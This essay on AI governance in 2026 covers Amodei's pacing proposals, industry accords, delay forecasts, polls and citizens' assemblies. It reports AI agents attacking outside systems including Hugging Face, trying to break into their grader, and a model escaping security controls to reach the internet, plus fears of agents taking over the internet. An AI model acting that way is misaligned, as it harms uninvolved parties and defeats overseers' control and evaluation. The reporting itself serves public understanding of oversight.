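Over the summer, several AI systems did things their developers had not authorized. In the most serious case, a large group of OpenAI's AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents also tried to break into the program grading them. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had paused some training or delayed some releases, "but neither is stopping". OpenAI also introduced an automatic pause if staff cannot resolve an alert within 30 minutes, according to Fortune (2026), though some safety experts thought the new controls did not go far enough.

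On 12 September Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down. He gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. He also feared that within six to twelve months, a group of agents as badly behaved as OpenAI's but more capable might be able to take over the entire internet. Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators roughly the access that its own employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety promises. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
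2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify that the other complies.

He now answered the question he had raised about 2023 by arguing that current models are capable enough to misbehave in interesting ways, so researchers could learn a lot from an extra year or two.

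Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said they agreed, as The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reported the next day. A researcher who had worked for both OpenAI and Anthropic had just left the industry, accusing both companies of "gambling with our lives". Altman promised to match the commitment on evaluators. He accepted that a greater focus on safety would have drawbacks but thought it worthwhile, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026). President Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the risks.

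The second step faced a legal obstacle. Competition law generally forbids rival companies from agreeing to hold back their products, because such agreements usually harm customers. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, reported that Amodei wanted an exemption from the US government. Without one, executives who all favor slowing down may break the law if they arrange to do it together.

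They also had to decide what to limit. In October, Altman described to OpenAI's employees three proposals the industry had discussed. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicted that OpenAI would find it hard to pace the technology, and harder to get every developer to agree on a method.

### The White House accord

On 29 September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as a one-page document that calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies for policing themselves.

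The accord does not ask anyone to slow down. It creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*) and mentions possible future laws only vaguely. Its signers disagreed about its purpose. Amodei called it "a start", whereas David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated it as proof that the companies had accepted responsibility. A moral promise is worth something when others can see whether a company keeps it, and outside evaluators could help check.

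### The November proposals

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) set out five principles for a federal law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. The first three would mostly make existing practices mandatory, while the last two would directly affect the speed of AI development.

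Under the speed limit, a company that trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later models, and a government agency could lengthen the wait. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that, under the fifth principle, the government would stop companies from training or releasing models above certain levels of capability until their safety and security had improved to match. Amodei also wanted a federal law to leave states free to be stricter. Mowshowitz (2026) strongly agreed in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, though he was otherwise critical of Amodei's essay.

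Anthropic took some of these steps without waiting for a law. It delayed the start of its next generation of models' pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. The delay is at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company will use the time to improve the next model's alignment (how reliably it behaves as people intend) and to protect it from theft. The company is also moving more than 100 additional technical staff to safety and security, and has paused the general release of new frontier models until it can better detect misuse. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research on its successors.

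Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own essay a few hours later. They proposed capping how far AI may surpass human intelligence and raising the cap as confidence in safety grew. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026), they did not explain how to enforce the cap or mention a role for government. They too could point to a sacrifice, because in September OpenAI had delayed training its most powerful models after one of them got around security controls and reached the internet without permission (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*).

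A cap needs a unit of measurement. OpenAI suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Pachocki admitted that laboratories would find it hard to compare their figures, and that perplexity does not capture the gains models make by reasoning at length. 凤凰网 adds that OpenAI calculated its published figures from its own private code, so outsiders cannot check them. Negotiators in Montreal had a much easier task because they could measure CFCs in tonnes.

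### What a six-week delay achieves

Eli Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimate that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, although they think their model slightly underestimates the effect (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay.

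In the same model, waiting periods have a larger effect than a single delay because they apply again to each new AI model. If Anthropic's 14-day wait continued throughout the period of rapid progress, it would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. A legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days would postpone the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. Lifland's figures for the legal version generously assume that it begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. All of these estimates are very uncertain, and the group that made them wants a much longer pause.

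The figures also leave out what Anthropic does with the time. Six weeks of work on security could prevent a theft even if it didn't delay any dangerous capability. But the figures show why voluntary restraint is hard to sustain. Amodei says leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a company with a three-month lead that delays its next model by six weeks risks about half of that lead. In return, everyone gets two or three more days to prepare. No company would do this often unless its rivals had to do the same.

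### What governments agreed

After a summit in September, the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, according to Axios in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump said they agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while the Chinese account mentioned keeping AI under human control.

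The US Treasury secretary also said that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America noted in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) that no written statement from the talks contained that agreement. An incident channel could still prevent a misunderstanding, as the direct line between Washington and Moscow was meant to do after the Cuban missile crisis. Neither the agreement nor the channel affects how fast either country develops AI.

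On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to allow outside testing "where appropriate" and to share warnings about serious incidents. The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) that the document has no deadlines and no common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. An agreement without the two leading countries could still be useful if it gave them a reason to join later, as the ozone treaty gave China and India, but outsiders lose nothing by ignoring this one.

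Two weeks later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on all countries to develop a global framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). He has no power to make them do it. If countries agreed on a binding framework by November 2027, they would have done so less than five years after the first open letter, whereas the Montreal Protocol came thirteen years after the first warning about CFCs. That would be some evidence that societies are learning to decide faster, though people had warned about uncontrollable machines long before 2023.

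Some rules are binding, including the American state laws and the European Union's AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. These laws may slow companies slightly by giving them more to do, but none of them limits how fast companies can develop AI.

| Step | Kind | Effect on how fast AI advances |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' statement, Paris Call, US-China remarks, UN appeal | Statements | None so far |
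| White House accord | Voluntary promise | None directly |
| Anthropic's delayed training run | Voluntary act | 2 to 3 days (Lifland) |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Voluntary act | 2 to 4 weeks if it continues (Lifland) |
| State disclosure laws, EU AI Act | Binding rules | Small and indirect |
| Commerce Department's June order | Binding rule | None directly; it limited foreign access |
| A legal wait of 60 to 90 days | Proposal for a binding rule | 2 to 5 months (Lifland) |

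### Polls on slowing AI

Americans have favoured caution about AI in polls. In July 2023, YouGov surveyed 1,001 American voters for the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation. It found that 72% preferred to slow down AI development and 8% preferred to speed it up.

When Gallup asked 3,128 American adults to choose in the spring of 2025, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this meant developing AI more slowly, and 9% wanted it to develop AI as fast as possible even if this meant fewer rules. That autumn the Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 American adults and found that 64% thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5% supported fast development without regulation.

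These results are similar enough that wording alone probably does not explain them. But two of the three sponsors were campaigning for restrictions, and the last question grouped people who want a delay with people who want a permanent ban. None of these questions asked people to accept a particular loss, such as a later cancer treatment or a Chinese lead in AI. Coleman and colleagues found that reducing the risk of extinction got much weaker support when people had to rank it against other aims.

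The polls also predate the incidents of 2026 and cover only the United States. They are good evidence that American politicians could slow AI without defying their voters, but much weaker evidence about how long voters would put up with the downsides.

### Slowing down in one country

Amodei bases his plan on the idea that the size of the risk depends on how carefully people build AI. An American law would bind all the leading American companies at once, so none of them would lose ground to another by being careful. He thinks restrictions on selling advanced chips to China would protect the American lead in the meantime. A year or two of extra research could then make the risks "very small". Another advantage is practical, since a single legislature could start the plan.

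Lifland doubts that a year or two would be enough. He and his colleagues think people will need many years to learn to build superintelligent AI safely, and the American lead over China is much shorter than that. Once the lead ran out, the United States would have to speed up again or let China overtake it. A law in one country also resembles the partial vote in Hauser's game, where more pools survived than with no vote but most were still lost.

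Amodei hopes that Anthropic's good practices will push other companies to copy them, and he says this works best if Anthropic is in the lead. Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI closely, objects that a company that races to the front also makes its competitors race. He also thinks Amodei asserts, but does not argue, that careful work can make the risks very small. Neither man can settle this by pointing to present models, because both are worried about much more capable ones.

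### Pausing to seek a treaty with China

The AI Futures Project wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown with China. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to go ahead, American companies would resume, but as slowly as they could without losing.

The United States would give something up by pausing AI research, so a pause would be better evidence of good faith than a speech. In 1946 each side wanted the other to take the first risk, and the talks failed. This time the United States, which is in the lead, would take it. That risk would be smaller than the one Gromyko asked the Americans to take, because they could not have quickly replaced the bombs they destroyed, whereas a country that pauses research keeps its computers and loses only time.

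Amodei replies that pausing is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He could also argue that a treaty usually takes longer to negotiate than the front-runner can safely pause. The nuclear test ban is a useful precedent for both sides, because the voluntary halt collapsed but a treaty still followed. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing in late 1958 while they negotiated. The Soviet Union resumed in September 1961 and the United States soon followed, but the three countries signed a treaty less than two years later.

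Much therefore depends on whether each country could check that the other was complying. Training a frontier model takes a very large number of specialized chips and a great deal of electricity, which makes it easier to find than a small biology laboratory. Research on better methods needs fewer computers, so inspectors would find it much harder to detect. Even a well-verified treaty would have to cover other countries as the technology became cheaper.

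### Not pausing at all

Some people think even a modest slowdown is a mistake, partly because of rivalry between countries. If AI becomes the main source of military power, a country that falls behind may be unable to defend itself. Amodei compares a country with a three-year lead to an army of Second World War marines facing medieval swordsmen. But this argument holds only if the first country to build such AI can control it. A government that expected to lose control would have no reason to want to win, and a rival that could see the same evidence would also have a reason to stop.

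The other reason is that people would die during a delay who could otherwise have been saved. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, expects AI to help cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If, for illustration, AI-driven medicine would save ten million lives a year, postponing it by one year would lead to ten million deaths, or about an eighth of 1% of everyone now alive. The delay would therefore save more lives on average than were lost if it reduced the risk of human extinction by more than an eighth of a percentage point, even without counting future generations.

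This calculation favours delay only if the extra time reduces the risk. A year's delay in which nobody learned anything useful would result in ten million deaths and leave the risk unchanged. But people who accept a serious risk of extinction and still oppose a slowdown must believe that extra time would make almost no difference. Someone who thinks the risk is negligible can consistently oppose a slowdown. Governments could also slow the riskiest research on general AI while approving new medicines faster. Amodei has called for both, the faster approvals in June and the slowdown in September.

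### Taking the decision away from the companies

Dave Karpf, who studies technology and politics at George Washington University, objects to letting AI companies decide. Much of what happened in 2026 supports his view. On the day of the White House accord, as Basu recounts, The New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed safety warnings months before its models began attacking outside systems. Anthropic raised $81 billion on the stock market, in the largest such sale on record, eleven days before it announced its delay, and it now has shareholders to satisfy. Even if every executive is sincere, the people who bear the risk did not choose these executives and cannot remove them.

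The companies' defenders can answer that hardly anyone else knows enough to judge a new model, and that it would be perverse to criticize a company for being careful before the law requires it. These arguments justify asking the companies for advice and welcoming their restraint, but not leaving them the final decision. Amodei largely agrees. In June he wrote that neither companies nor governments could safely be "fully entrusted" with AI, and he has asked Congress to bind his own company. He also wants defined procedures for blocking models, because politicians could use that power against companies they dislike.

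### Whether superintelligence is inevitable

All of these positions assume that people may soon build superintelligence. James O'Sullivan, who teaches digital humanities at University College Cork, criticizes that assumption in *The Politics of Superintelligence* (2025). He argues that talk of its inevitable arrival gives power to people who claim they can manage it, and draws attention away from harms AI already causes, such as surveillance and biased decisions. The prediction can also help make itself true, because investors, governments and engineers who believe that somebody will build superintelligence anyway have a reason to help build it first.

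O'Sullivan is right that inevitability is a convenient belief for anyone who wants to go ahead. Amodei's statement that other companies would build AI if his did not is true only as long as enough people act on it. But a danger can be real without being inevitable, and the signers of the 2025 statement feared superintelligence while still thinking people could choose not to build it. The rapid progress of 2026 also makes it harder to dismiss the subject as a distraction, and the unauthorized attacks that summer did harm at the time as well as being warnings of later harm.

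### The four tests

Researchers and company leaders have warned publicly about the dangers of AI since at least 2023, and heads of government now discuss them. It is not yet clear whether they noticed "in time". The harm so far has been reversible, but the second part of the test is whether people can still change course, and changing course becomes harder as more money and jobs depend on AI.

The moral argument has been unusually open. The heads of AI companies publish long essays about whether their own work is justified, and employees, critics and the Secretary-General of the United Nations answer them. People outside the industry have taken part mostly by signing public statements or answering polls, though a few countries have held citizens' assemblies on AI. People in poorer countries have had very little say. The companies still make their most important choices in private, such as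 when to begin training a model.

Nobody has made a binding decision about the pace of AI. Some places have binding rules on disclosure and risk management, and the June order shows that the US government can restrict a model overnight. The lack of a decision on pace could change within months, because a new Congress meets in January 2027 and Lotz reports that calls for restrictions are growing in Washington.

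It is too early to say whether anyone would stick to such a decision. Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next model until January and has promised to extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by then. Outsiders will be able to see whether the date moves, but only Anthropic decides what counts as enough progress.

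## Citizens' assemblies and deliberative polls

Opinion polls suggest that most Americans want AI to develop more slowly, but respondents did not hear the arguments first. Citizens' assemblies and deliberative polls try to find out what the public would think if it did. A citizens' assembly is a group chosen by lot to resemble the population, which hears evidence, deliberates and makes recommendations. Deliberating means weighing reasons together before deciding, rather than bargaining or only counting votes. In a deliberative poll, which the American political scientist James Fishkin devised in 1988, a random sample also hears evidence and deliberates, but instead of making recommendations, participants are surveyed before and after to see whether their opinions have changed.

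### How an assembly works

EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a small, fairly typical assembly that met in November 2025 at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne. The organizers wrote to 7,000 randomly chosen residents of French-speaking Switzerland. Of these, 734 completed a survey and 177 were willing to attend for four days. The organizers drew 40 names from the volunteers, adjusting each person's chance of selection so the group would resemble the population in age, sex, education and political views.

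The adjustment matters because volunteers differ from the other people surveyed. About 11% of the people who completed the survey placed themselves well to the right politically, compared with only 7% of the volunteers and 8% of the final group. The organizers could not correct for traits they had not measured, such as interest in politics, and only one in forty of the people invited was both willing and available.

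Members of an assembly first learn about the subject. The Swiss group questioned an EPFL professor, a specialist from a digital policy association, and two members of parliament from different parties. Members then talk in small groups, where a facilitator makes sure everyone gets to speak. According to *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026), organizers often use a seating plan to mix people of different backgrounds and opinions.

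Next the members write recommendations. The Swiss groups began with eight clusters of issues, cut them to five, and drafted proposals on each. All 40 members then debated the drafts, voted where they disagreed, and watched the final wording change on a large screen. Some assemblies pass on only recommendations that more than 75% of members support.

Finally, the government responds to the assembly's recommendations. In Ireland, a parliamentary committee studies them and reports to the government. No public authority had asked for the Swiss assembly, so none had to respond to it.

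### America in One Room

The best-known deliberative poll, America in One Room, brought 523 registered voters from 47 states to Texas for a long weekend in September 2019 to discuss immigration, healthcare, the economy, the environment and foreign policy. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) compared them with a control group of 844 people who answered the same questions but stayed at home. The control group helped the researchers separate the effect of the discussions from that of the week's news.

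Before the weekend, Democrats and Republicans were extremely far apart on 26 of the 49 proposals in the survey. Afterwards they were closer on 22 of the 26, and 19 of these changes were statistically significant, according to Stanford News (2021). Republican support for forcing undocumented immigrants to leave fell from 79% to 40%, and Democratic support for giving every newborn a government bond fell from 62% to 21%. Participants also came to dislike the other party much less.

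Most of the changes in opinion did not last once participants went home from the weekend to the same friends, news and politicians. PolicyEd (2022) reports that they eventually returned to their old views but remained more active in civic life. Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) found in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* that participants also voted differently from the control group a year later.

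### The Irish assembly on abortion

Ireland provides the best example of an assembly that led to a binding decision on a moral question. From 1983, the Irish constitution gave a fetus the same right to life as its mother, which made nearly all abortions illegal. Only a referendum could change this, and for years the main parties avoided holding one.

In 2016 parliament set up an assembly of 99 citizens under a Supreme Court judge. Over five weekends they heard from doctors, lawyers, ethicists and campaigners on both sides, and listened to recordings of women describing their experiences. In April 2017, 87% of the members who voted said the constitutional provision should not stay as it was, and 64% said abortion should be available for any reason, most of them with a time limit. A parliamentary committee then recommended repealing the provision and allowing abortion on request up to 12 weeks.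 On 25 May 2018, 66.4% of voters chose repeal, and the new law took effect the following January.

The assembly probably did not change many voters' minds. In an exit poll, about three-quarters of voters said the campaign had not affected their choice. Its effect on politicians was more important. Politicians learned from it that a cross-section of the public would go further than they had dared to propose, and they got a plan they had not written.

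Voters do not always accept proposals that come from an assembly. In March 2024 the Irish rejected two constitutional amendments, with about 68% voting against the one on the family and 74% against the one on care. Both began as recommendations from a later assembly, but the government had changed the wording.

### Why discussion sometimes makes people more extreme

David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie found the opposite of Fishkin's result in Colorado in 2005. They recruited about 60 people from Boulder, a liberal city, and Colorado Springs, a conservative one, and screened out those who did not fit their city's politics. Groups of about six people from the same city discussed climate change, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Afterwards, people from Boulder were more liberal than before and people from Colorado Springs were more conservative, even in their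 private answers. Members of each group also agreed with one another more.

This effect is called group polarization. In a like-minded group, most arguments support the same side, so people mainly hear new reasons for what they already believe. They also become more confident when others agree with them, and some move further in the group's direction to gain the others' approval.

| | Colorado, 2005 | America in One Room, 2019 |
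|---|---|---|
| Members of each group | People with similar politics | A random mix of voters |
| Evidence | None provided | Balanced briefing and questions to experts |
| Moderator | None | One in each group |
| Time | Minutes for each issue | A long weekend |
| Goal | A group answer, if possible | No group answer |
| Result | The two cities moved further apart | The two parties moved closer together |

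The lottery makes like-minded groups rare. If the public is evenly divided on a question, nine or more people in a randomly chosen group of ten will be on the same side only about 2% of the time. But the two studies differed in so many ways that comparing them cannot show which difference mattered most.

In a Finnish experiment published in 2019, Kim Strandberg and two colleagues put like-minded people into groups to discuss the status of the Swedish language in Finland. Some groups talked freely, while others had a facilitator and rules for respectful discussion. Only the groups that talked freely became more extreme. Good moderation can therefore prevent polarization even among like-minded people, at least on that subject. This matters for technology because experts, company employees and campaigners often discuss it mainly among themselves.

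### The French climate convention

In France, a citizens' assembly produced a detailed climate plan, but the government and parliament discarded or weakened most of it. After the "yellow vest" protests against a fuel tax, President Emmanuel Macron asked 150 citizens chosen by lot how France could fairly cut its greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from their 1990 level by 2030. They met from October 2019 to June 2020 and made 149 proposals. Macron had promised to send their proposals "without filter" to parliament or a referendum, or to put them directly into force.

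He rejected three of them almost immediately. In March 2021 the environmental news site Reporterre reported that the government had adopted only about 10% of the proposals (some 15) unchanged, weakened over a third and rejected more than half. The government said it had adopted around a hundred wholly or partly. The difference depends largely on whether a weakened proposal counts as adopted. For example, the citizens wanted to end domestic flights wherever a train took less than four hours, but the law set the limit at two and a half. The members gave the government an average grade of 3.3 out of 10 for how well it had taken up their proposals.

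Macron's promise did not bind anyone else. Ministries rewrote the proposals, industries lobbied against those that would cost them money, and members of parliament pointed out that voters had elected them, not the 150. The government dropped a planned referendum on putting climate protection into the constitution because the two houses of parliament could not agree on the wording. The Irish assembly had asked for one main change that only voters could make, so its proposal was much harder to weaken piece by piece.

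### Assemblies and deliberative polls on AI

Deliberation on AI has become common since 2023, but most of it has been about how to use AI rather than whether to slow it down.

| | Who took part | Question | Main conclusions | Who had to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irish citizens' jury, 2024 | 24 people | How should healthcare use AI? | Strong laws, and AI that always works alongside humans | Nobody |
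| Swiss assembly, 2025 | 40 people | What should politicians and society do about AI? | A federal AI office, a label for human work, and a levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses | Nobody |
| Industry-Wide Forum, 2025 | 503 people in the US and India | How should AI agents be used? | Agents for low-risk tasks, and human approval for riskier ones | Nobody |

A patients' organization ran the Irish jury, which made 25 recommendations, according to The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* (2025). *People Shaping AI*, from Fishkin's Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, describes the forum on AI agents that the lab organized with Meta, Microsoft and four other companies. Participants were wary of letting agents handle medical or financial tasks, but were more open to it if a person had to approve the final step. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum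 on AI Agents* adds that they wanted to know whenever they were dealing with an AI. Meta calls public consultation an important step but does not promise to change its products.

The Swiss members went further than the companies' participants. They wanted limits on AI's ability to make decisions by itself, and they thought AI was perhaps developing too fast "for the pace of politics", much as Amodei did in June. But they did not propose a slowdown. In the survey beforehand, 63% of respondents were very or extremely concerned that AI might become too powerful or uncontrollable, but none of the five issues the assembly chose was mainly about this danger.

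In June 2026 an Irish parliamentary committee recommended a citizens' assembly on AI and digital technology, according to Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A University of Edinburgh report recommends that the British government set up a permanent one. Either could have the official standing that the Swiss assembly lacked if the government also agreed to respond to it.

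### Assemblies for the whole world

A national assembly can speak only for its own country, but some decisions about AI affect everyone. In 2021 an assembly of 100 people from around the world discussed climate change. In *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, Patel and Wilson (2025) reported that organizers were setting up a larger institution that could later discuss AI.

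In a global assembly of 100 people, each member would represent about 82 million of the world's roughly 8.2 billion people. India and China would get about 35 seats between them, the United States would get four, and Ireland would have about a one in fifteen chance of getting any. On an evenly divided question, a random sample of 100 can differ from world opinion by ten percentage points. A larger assembly would reduce this error but make it harder to hold a single conversation.

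Deliberative polls have included far more people by dividing them into groups. More than 6,300 people from 32 countries took part in a 2022 poll on virtual reality, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab. In a later poll on generative AI, about 900 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey deliberated in separate national groups. Stanford FSI's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* says this can be seen as five independent deliberations. Separate national deliberations can show where different publics agree, but they do not test whether participants from different countries could persuade each other.

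*How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, by the Yale political theorist Hélène Landemore, proposes a global deliberation in three stages. AI companies would first use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what AI should and should never do, and produce a draft within months. Next, people would discuss the draft with one another online. National assemblies and finally a global one would then revise or replace it. Landemore expects the result to have moral force like that of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. No court can enforce the Declaration directly, but governments that ignore it damage their reputations.

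Landemore admits that chatbot users do not represent humanity. She also cites an Economist investigation that found AI models often give more extreme answers about values than the average person in the 88 countries covered by a world survey. A model that summarized everyone's answers could push them towards its own.

In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang (2026) call for a global assembly to help countries slow AI down together. They argue that the AI race is a "stag hunt", in which every party prefers a shared slowdown but will race if it expects others to. Suppose a shared slowdown is worth 10 to each country, racing is worth 3, and slowing down while a rival races is worth nothing. With one rival, a country does better to slow down if it thinks the rival is more than 30% likely to do so too. With nine rivals, any of whom can spoil the slowdown,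 each must be about 87.5% likely to cooperate. Landemore and Tang conclude that countries need reassurance more than coercion, and that reassurance requires inspection and a witness all sides trust.

An assembly independent of companies and governments might be such a witness, though it would still depend on somebody else's inspectors. Reassurance also works only if every important party prefers a shared slowdown to a race. A government might prefer to race, as Stalin did in 1946, perhaps because it is confident that it could control superintelligence.

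Timing is also difficult. *World citizen assembly about AI announcement*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, imagines a world assembly on climate in the early 1970s. The assembly might have decided that air pollution was urgent and warming could wait, and politicians could then have cited that decision for decades. An assembly on AI could avoid this by meeting again as the evidence changes. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* suggests that an assembly could also set limits in advance on what officials may do in an emergency, when there would be no time to deliberate.

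### The Habermas Machine

If deliberation is hard to scale because people can't all talk to one another, AI might help by talking to each of them separately. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested this at Google DeepMind with an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine, described in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. They named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that people who reason together under ideal conditions will reach agreement.

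Each member of a small group, usually five people, privately writes a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many statements for the group. Another predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and the system uses these predictions to hold a simulated election. The members, who never talk to one another, then rank the best drafts themselves and criticize the winner, which the system revises.

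The study had 5,734 participants in Britain. In one experiment, a randomly chosen member of each group also wrote a statement and earned a bonus if the group preferred it. Members chose the machine's statement over the person's 56% of the time. The human mediators were not professionals, so the study shows that the machine can do better than a motivated amateur.

Groups also became less divided. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the difference between the percentages for and against a position, which rose by about eight points on average. In a group of five, one person changing sides shifts this difference by 40 points, so the average rise is equivalent to one person changing sides in every five discussions. In one set of groups, unanimous agreement rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. People who only read one another's opinions did not move closer together.

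People with minority views made up 29% of members on average and had about 29% of the influence on the first statements, rising to about 36% after members criticized those statements. The researchers then held a virtual assembly of 200 people who resembled the British population. Support for reducing the number of prisoners rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making asylum easier rose from 39% to 51%, but opinions on Brexit did not change. The assembly had no expert witnesses, and the machine cannot check facts.

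### What researchers have found since 2024

Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, suggest that the machine could work with large populations by combining small groups. A thousand people could form 100 tables of ten, and the machine would find common ground at each table, then among ten tables at a time, and finally among the ten resulting clusters. In principle, ten such rounds would cover everyone alive.

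However, repeated grouping can distort the result. If every stage followed a simple majority, six people at each of six tables in each of six clusters, or 216 people, could decide for all 1,000 residents. The Habermas Machine gives minorities more weight than a simple majority would, but the 2024 study tested only small groups. Tessler and colleagues also warn that statements meant to please very large groups could become bland, and that it is already difficult for a person to check whether a summary of 1,000 opinions includes any that nobody held.

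AI can influence a discussion without anyone noticing. In the experiments in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), groups decided how to divide real money among charities. Participants preferred having an AI facilitator, although it did not significantly increase agreement. But one version reduced the share that went to a women's charity by 5.5 percentage points. Participants who liked the facilitator and thought it neutral would have had no reason to look for this effect.

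Some critics doubt whether the Habermas Machine should aim for agreement. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes an objection by the scholar Volpe that a system designed to maximize agreement may conflict with people's freedom to argue and disagree. In a letter summarized in MINT Lab's *Letter in Science (2025)*, the political philosopher Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg say they think participants may have trusted the machine partly because they mistook its designers' choices for objectivity. Tessler and colleagues had anticipated the concern about agreement, arguing that people can endorse a statement as a fair account of their disagreement. That is a good answer when the statement makes the disagreement clear, but a group can also agree on vague wording that hides it.

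*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reports a study in which people were less willing to join a discussion when AI would run it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. An AI-mediated assembly on AI could therefore lose many of the people whose objections it most needs to hear.

In *HABERMOLT*, Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) let AI agents deliberate for their users, because human attention limits how many people can take part. This would make huge assemblies easy to hold, but it would also remove the main effect of America in One Room, in which people changed their minds after listening to others. If an agent finds a good argument against its user's opinion, the user still has to hear it and think about it.

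### Whether a changed opinion is a better one

Fishkin's control group shows that deliberation changed people's opinions, but not that it improved them. People might change their minds because an argument is good, or because the most confident person at the table is persuasive. Researchers can check whether people ended up closer to the truth on a factual question, but they have no known correct answer to check against on abortion or on how much risk to accept from AI.

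Deliberative polls show some signs of improving participants' opinions. Participants usually know more about the subject afterwards, and their preferences fit together better. In a 2013 study of several polls, Christian List, Fishkin and two colleagues reported that deliberation brought people's preferences closer to fitting a single left-to-right scale, which makes contradictory majorities less likely. The effect was stronger on issues the public had thought little about, which probably include most new technologies.

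These are improvements in reasoning, and not necessarily in values. A group could know all the facts, be consistent and still be cruel. The best defence of deliberation is that people who have heard the other side, and had to justify themselves to those who would suffer, have had more chances to notice a moral mistake. This makes a deliberated opinion more trustworthy than an ordinary poll answer, but not certain to be right. The return to old views after America in One Room is hard to interpret, because participants may have forgotten good reasons for changing their minds or may no longer have felt pressure from the group.

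### Who frames the question

Organizers choose the question, the experts and the briefing papers, so they can influence the result without telling anyone what to think. The Swiss assembly met at EPFL's AI Center, which helped pay for it, and one of the Center's professors gave the main introduction to AI. Among other proposals, the assembly called for lasting public funding for AI research and named EPFL as an example. Members also came to view AI more favourably. They rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, but people who had been subtly steered might give the same rating.

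None of this shows that the organizers did anything wrong. In the survey before the assembly, more people trusted universities than any other institution, and the members chose their own issues. They also made proposals that the AI industry would dislike, such as the levy for job losses. But an assembly run by trade unions or by an AI company might have heard different experts and written different proposals.

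The choice of question can be even more important. The forum on AI agents asked how people should use agents and where users saw the most value in them, but not whether companies should build more capable agents at all. Moats and Ganguly (2025), in *Bringing AI participation down to scale*, studied a programme in which OpenAI paid ten teams to design ways for the public to influence AI. They found that the teams shared several unspoken assumptions, and suggested that other forms of participation might have to come from outside the industry.

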